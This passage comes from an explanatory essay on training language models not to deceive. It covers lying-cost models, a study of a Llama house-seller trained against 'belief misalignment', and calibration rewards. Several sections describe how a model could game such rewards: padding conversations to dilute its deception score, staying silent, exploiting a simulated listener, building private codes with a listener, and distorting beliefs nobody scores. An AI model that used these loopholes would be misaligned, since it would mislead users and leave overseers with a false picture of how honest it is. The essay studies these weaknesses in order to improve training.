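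In earlier economic models where lying is penalised, a heavy penalty leads to full disclosure because the speaker can only name a state, such as "guilty" or "innocent", and must name the true one to avoid the penalty. Making an AI system answer yes or no would have a similar effect if it knew the answer, but would force it to guess if it didn't.

The shape of the penalty also affects whether the speaker exaggerates. With plain distance, the penalty grows in proportion to the exaggeration, even when the exaggeration is slight. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the calibration part of the log loss, a slight exaggeration incurs almost no penalty, so the speaker always gains from some exaggeration. If λ is 2, the prosecutor says "70%" about defendants who are 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge, who expects this, reads "70%" as 50%. The squared gap in the Brier loss penalises small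 exaggerations just as lightly.

### When a heavier penalty leaves the listener worse off

In Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, the penalty depends on what the listener comes to believe. If Alice tells Bob at midday that it is midnight, and they are both standing outdoors, she pays nothing because he doesn't believe her. The speaker pays for departing from the disclosure policy the listener expects:

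penalty = α × (distance between the belief the message produces and the belief the expected message would have produced)

Applied to the courtroom, their results look like this:

| Penalty rate α | Belief in guilt after an incriminating report | Convicted | Wrong verdicts | Average Brier harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No believable reports | 0% | 30% | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 30% | 0% | −0.21 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 45% | 15% | −0.11 |
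| 2 or more | 50% | 60% | 30% | −0.06 |

At a rate of 1, the judge gets every verdict right. Doubling the rate brings back the 30 wrongful convictions. With a light penalty, the prosecutor is believable only if a false report would move the judge's belief a long way, so his reports have to be sharp. A heavier penalty makes him believable even when his reports are vague, and he uses that to tell her less. (At rates from 1 up to 2 he has other policies that suit him equally well. The table shows the one that is best for the judge.)

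A heavier penalty can also help the listener. Suppose a surveyor rates damp on a scale from 0 to 1, all levels are equally likely, and the surveyor always wants the client's estimate to be 0.1 too high. For both, the loss from an error is proportional to its square. With no penalty, the surveyor can credibly distinguish only two grades of damp. With α at 0.1, the surveyor can distinguish three, and at 0.2 the surveyor can report the exact level. Unlike the prosecutor in the courtroom example, this surveyor would choose to be precise if the client trusted the reports.

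Unlike a harm score, this penalty can apply to someone who tells the truth. If the prosecutor's policy calls for an incriminating report about an innocent man but the prosecutor clears him, the prosecutor is penalised for moving the judge's belief away from the expected one, even though he moved it towards the truth.

### The house seller after training

The speakers in these models face listeners who know what to expect from them. A language model in training usually faces a simulated listener with faults of its own. In October 2025, Abdulhai and colleagues reported what happened when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play the house seller, using about 9,700 dialogues for training and 2,400 for testing:

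| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on sample conversations | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, aiming for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, aiming for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, aiming for low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, aiming for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

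PPO and REINFORCE are reinforcement-learning methods, and KTO learns from examples marked as good or bad. The paper's headline result came from PPO, which reduced deception by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. Percentage changes mean little on this scale, but the fall from 0.49 to 0.11 is still large.

Abdulhai and colleagues say the PPO model achieved this "without significant sacrifice to task performance". That is doubtful, because its task reward fell by 0.13, or a quarter. Rewards vary a lot between conversations, but this drop would be about four standard errors even with only 100 test conversations per model.

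However, the training methods themselves, rather than the penalty, may have caused the drop by making the model a worse seller, since the KTO run trained only for task reward also ended up at 0.40. A PPO run trained only for task reward would help to settle this, but the results don't include one. Some of the lost reward may also have come from showings that only a misled buyer would have attended.

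Filtered fine-tuning seems to offer a better trade-off than PPO. It presumably teaches the model to imitate only the conversations that scored well, and it halved the misalignment score while barely reducing reward. Compared with filtered fine-tuning, PPO lowers misalignment by another 0.14 but also lowers reward by 0.12.

Abdulhai and colleagues judged the PPO model by the same score they had trained it to lower. They don't report whether it told fewer falsehoods or whether people found it less deceptive. They describe the facts about the house as fixed while the buyers' preferences vary. If every conversation used the same facts, the model could have lowered its score by memorising five statements. However, one of the paper's sample conversations uses different facts.

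The formula has a loophole because it divides the change in the buyer's beliefs by the number of messages the seller sends. A seller who creates one false belief scores +0.5 after two messages but only +0.1 after ten, so he can cut his score by 80% by adding eight messages about the weather. Using the total change would close the loophole, but long conversations would then tend to get more extreme scores, which could make training less stable.

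### Rewarding text that helps people forecast

One can also reward a model for writing text that helps its readers make good forecasts, that is, for minimising their loss after they read it. This gives the model the same incentives as minimising the harm score, because nothing it writes can change the readers' loss before the message.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model this way in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. The model first wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model merged them into a summary whose stated confidence in each claim reflected how often the claim appeared. If nine paragraphs in ten named the same band, for example, the summary would express about 90% confidence in that answer. The small model learned to write like the summaries. Then, during reinforcement learning, it wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader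 used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a trivia question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer.

Band and colleagues compared the new model with one trained only to get its facts right. Both human and simulated readers of the new model's text made forecasts that were much better calibrated and at least roughly as accurate.

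Several later projects score the model's stated confidence without considering the reader. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses proper scoring rules to train models to say how sure they are of an answer, instead of rewarding only right answers. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to attach a numerical confidence to each statement in a longer text. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, consider readers and allow for people inferring different probabilities from the same words. They rewrite the model's answers with better-chosen hedges, without retraining the model, and this improved calibration by up to 58%. Language models, not people, judged how confident the answers sounded.

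The choice of scoring rule affects what a model learns, even among rules that all reward honesty. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model to forecast news events under five strictly proper rules. The copy trained on the log loss had the smallest average gap between its probabilities and the actual frequencies, 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the Brier loss. The Brier copy was slightly better at telling events that happened from events that didn't. A rule that concentrates on probabilities near one half left the gap at 0.095, not much better than the untrained model's 0.110. Most of these figures come from a single training run per rule, so repeated runs may not reproduce the small differences.

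Scoring a model's own probabilities avoids the quirks of a simulated reader, but it does nothing about selective disclosure. Sam could attach perfectly calibrated probabilities to everything he says about the house and still never mention January.

### Saying nothing

An AI can gain by staying silent if training penalises positive harm scores but gives no credit for negative ones. Suppose Sam is selling a house with a basement that floods, and a bid from Luca is worth 1 to him. Luca puts the risk of flooding at 30%, bids on any house where he thinks the risk is below a third, and infers nothing from silence. If Sam says nothing, he gets the bid and a harm score of zero. If he tells Luca about the flooding, he loses the bid, but Luca's Brier loss falls by 0.49, giving a harm score of −0.49. No penalty on positive scores alone, however heavy, would make Sam tell him. If negative scores also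 count, Sam does better by telling him once the weight on the harm score exceeds 1/0.49, or about 2.

Crediting improvements to a listener's beliefs also rewards the model for telling people things they never asked about. Scoring only the questions that matter to the listener's decision reduces this problem, but somebody has to choose those questions.

A model that doesn't know the answer can still help the user by listing plausible answers and saying how likely each one is. Band and colleagues argue that a refusal gives the user neither. A doctor, for example, can do more with "probably A, but possibly B or C" than with a refusal.

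Vague claims also withhold information, though less than silence does. When Band and colleagues had their models write biographies, a task the models had not been trained on, the models made a higher share of imprecise but correct claims. One biography of a racing-car designer expressed doubt about the details of his career but certainty that he had made "a profound impact" on Formula 1. Such claims raise a model's accuracy when researchers count correct statements. They add little to a score based on a reader's forecasts if the questions are specific, since a reader who learns only of a profound impact still can't say which teams the designer worked for.

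### Exploiting the simulated listener

The reader that Band and colleagues used in training first listed the possible answers in a paragraph, then gave each one a probability separately, so the probabilities didn't have to add up to 100%. A paragraph that led the reader to give every answer 100% would have earned the highest possible reward without giving a person any information. Band and colleagues added a penalty for totals that differ from 100%, and proved that a large enough penalty makes the rule strictly proper again.

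Band and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting too far from the way it wrote before reinforcement learning, to stop it from learning tricks that work only on the simulated reader. Turtel and colleagues left out such a penalty because it makes a model balance forecast quality against similarity to its earlier version. Leaving it out was safer for them than it would have been for Band and colleagues, because they scored the model's own forecasts against real events and had no simulated reader for the model to exploit.

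Simulated listeners may also interpret words differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human interpretations of 115 expressions of uncertainty and found that language models often treat words like "possible" as less uncertain than people do. Suppose Sam says it is possible that the basement floods, and it does. If a simulated Luca's probability of a flood rises from 40% to 80%, Sam's harm score is −0.32. But if the real Luca takes the remark as a polite formality and stays at 40%, Sam gets credit for an improvement in Luca's beliefs that didn't happen. Stating probabilities as numbers reduces the problem, but it makes conversation stilted, and some people find numbers hard to use.

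If the listener learns alongside the speaker, the two may develop a private code. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), which rewards a speaker model when a listener model can answer questions from its summaries, limits this by keeping the listener fixed, so that it can't adapt to the speaker's inventions. But a fixed listener also has fixed weaknesses, which the speaker may find over a long training run. Training against several different listeners and testing on one not used in training would help, but would take more computing. Band and colleagues' test with human readers is stronger still, but few projects could afford to run such a test throughout training.

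The instructions given to the listener also affect what the model learns. Band and colleagues were interested in people who rely heavily on the model, so they told their readers, both human and simulated, to ignore what they already knew about the answer. This makes the text's effect easier to isolate, but it also means the model isn't trained to correct misconceptions or to talk to someone who might spot a false claim.

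### Beliefs that nobody scores

A true statement can improve a belief that the researcher scores and damage one that the researcher doesn't. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, which leads the buyer to conclude wrongly that it has many bedrooms. Suppose the buyer's confidence rises from 50% to 95% that the house has many bathrooms, and from 50% to 80% that it has many bedrooms. The seller's harm score is −0.25 if only the belief about bathrooms is counted, but +0.14 if both beliefs are.

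Abdulhai and colleagues kept such connections out of their tasks because human raters would have found them hard to judge. Their training results therefore don't show whether a seller would learn to exploit these connections.

The best protection is to draw the scored questions at random after the conversation has ended, so that the speaker can't tell which beliefs are safe to distort. The questions must come from a long list that includes questions about the bedrooms. The reward then depends partly on which questions are drawn, so the researcher needs more conversations to get a reliable signal.

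There is some evidence that calibration learned on scored claims carries over to unscored ones. Band and colleagues scored one question per paragraph in training, but when they later checked the biographies claim by claim, the stated confidence was reasonably well calibrated throughout. However, unlike a seller, their model had nothing to gain from misleading anyone about the rest of the paragraph.

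### Correcting people with falsehoods

If a listener reacts too little to evidence, a speaker can lower the harm score by exaggerating, as the surveyor did when he told a cautious Luca "certain" instead of "80%". A rule against false statements would not penalise this when the basement floods, because the surveyor's prediction is then correct. Guo and Shmaya's penalty would apply, since only 80% of the houses he calls certain to flood do. Adding a penalty on plain distance, at a rate of 0.2, to the Brier harm score would be enough to make "80%" his best report, but Luca's beliefs would then be less accurate.

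Most false statements don't include a probability. If Sam falsely says the basement floods every month to convince Luca that it floods at all, only a separate rule against false statements will penalise him. Such a rule would also penalise him for lies that Luca ignores, while a harm score would not. On its own, the rule would encourage a model to make true but misleading statements, so it needs to be combined with the harm score.

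The rule also has problems. Somebody has to decide which statements are false, and a judging model will make mistakes that the speaker can learn to exploit. If the rule compares statements with the facts, it punishes honest errors. Comparing them with the model's beliefs instead would require researchers to find out what the model believes. The rule also forbids some helpful falsehoods, including simplifications like the teacher's statement about the boiling point, unless somebody writes in an exception.
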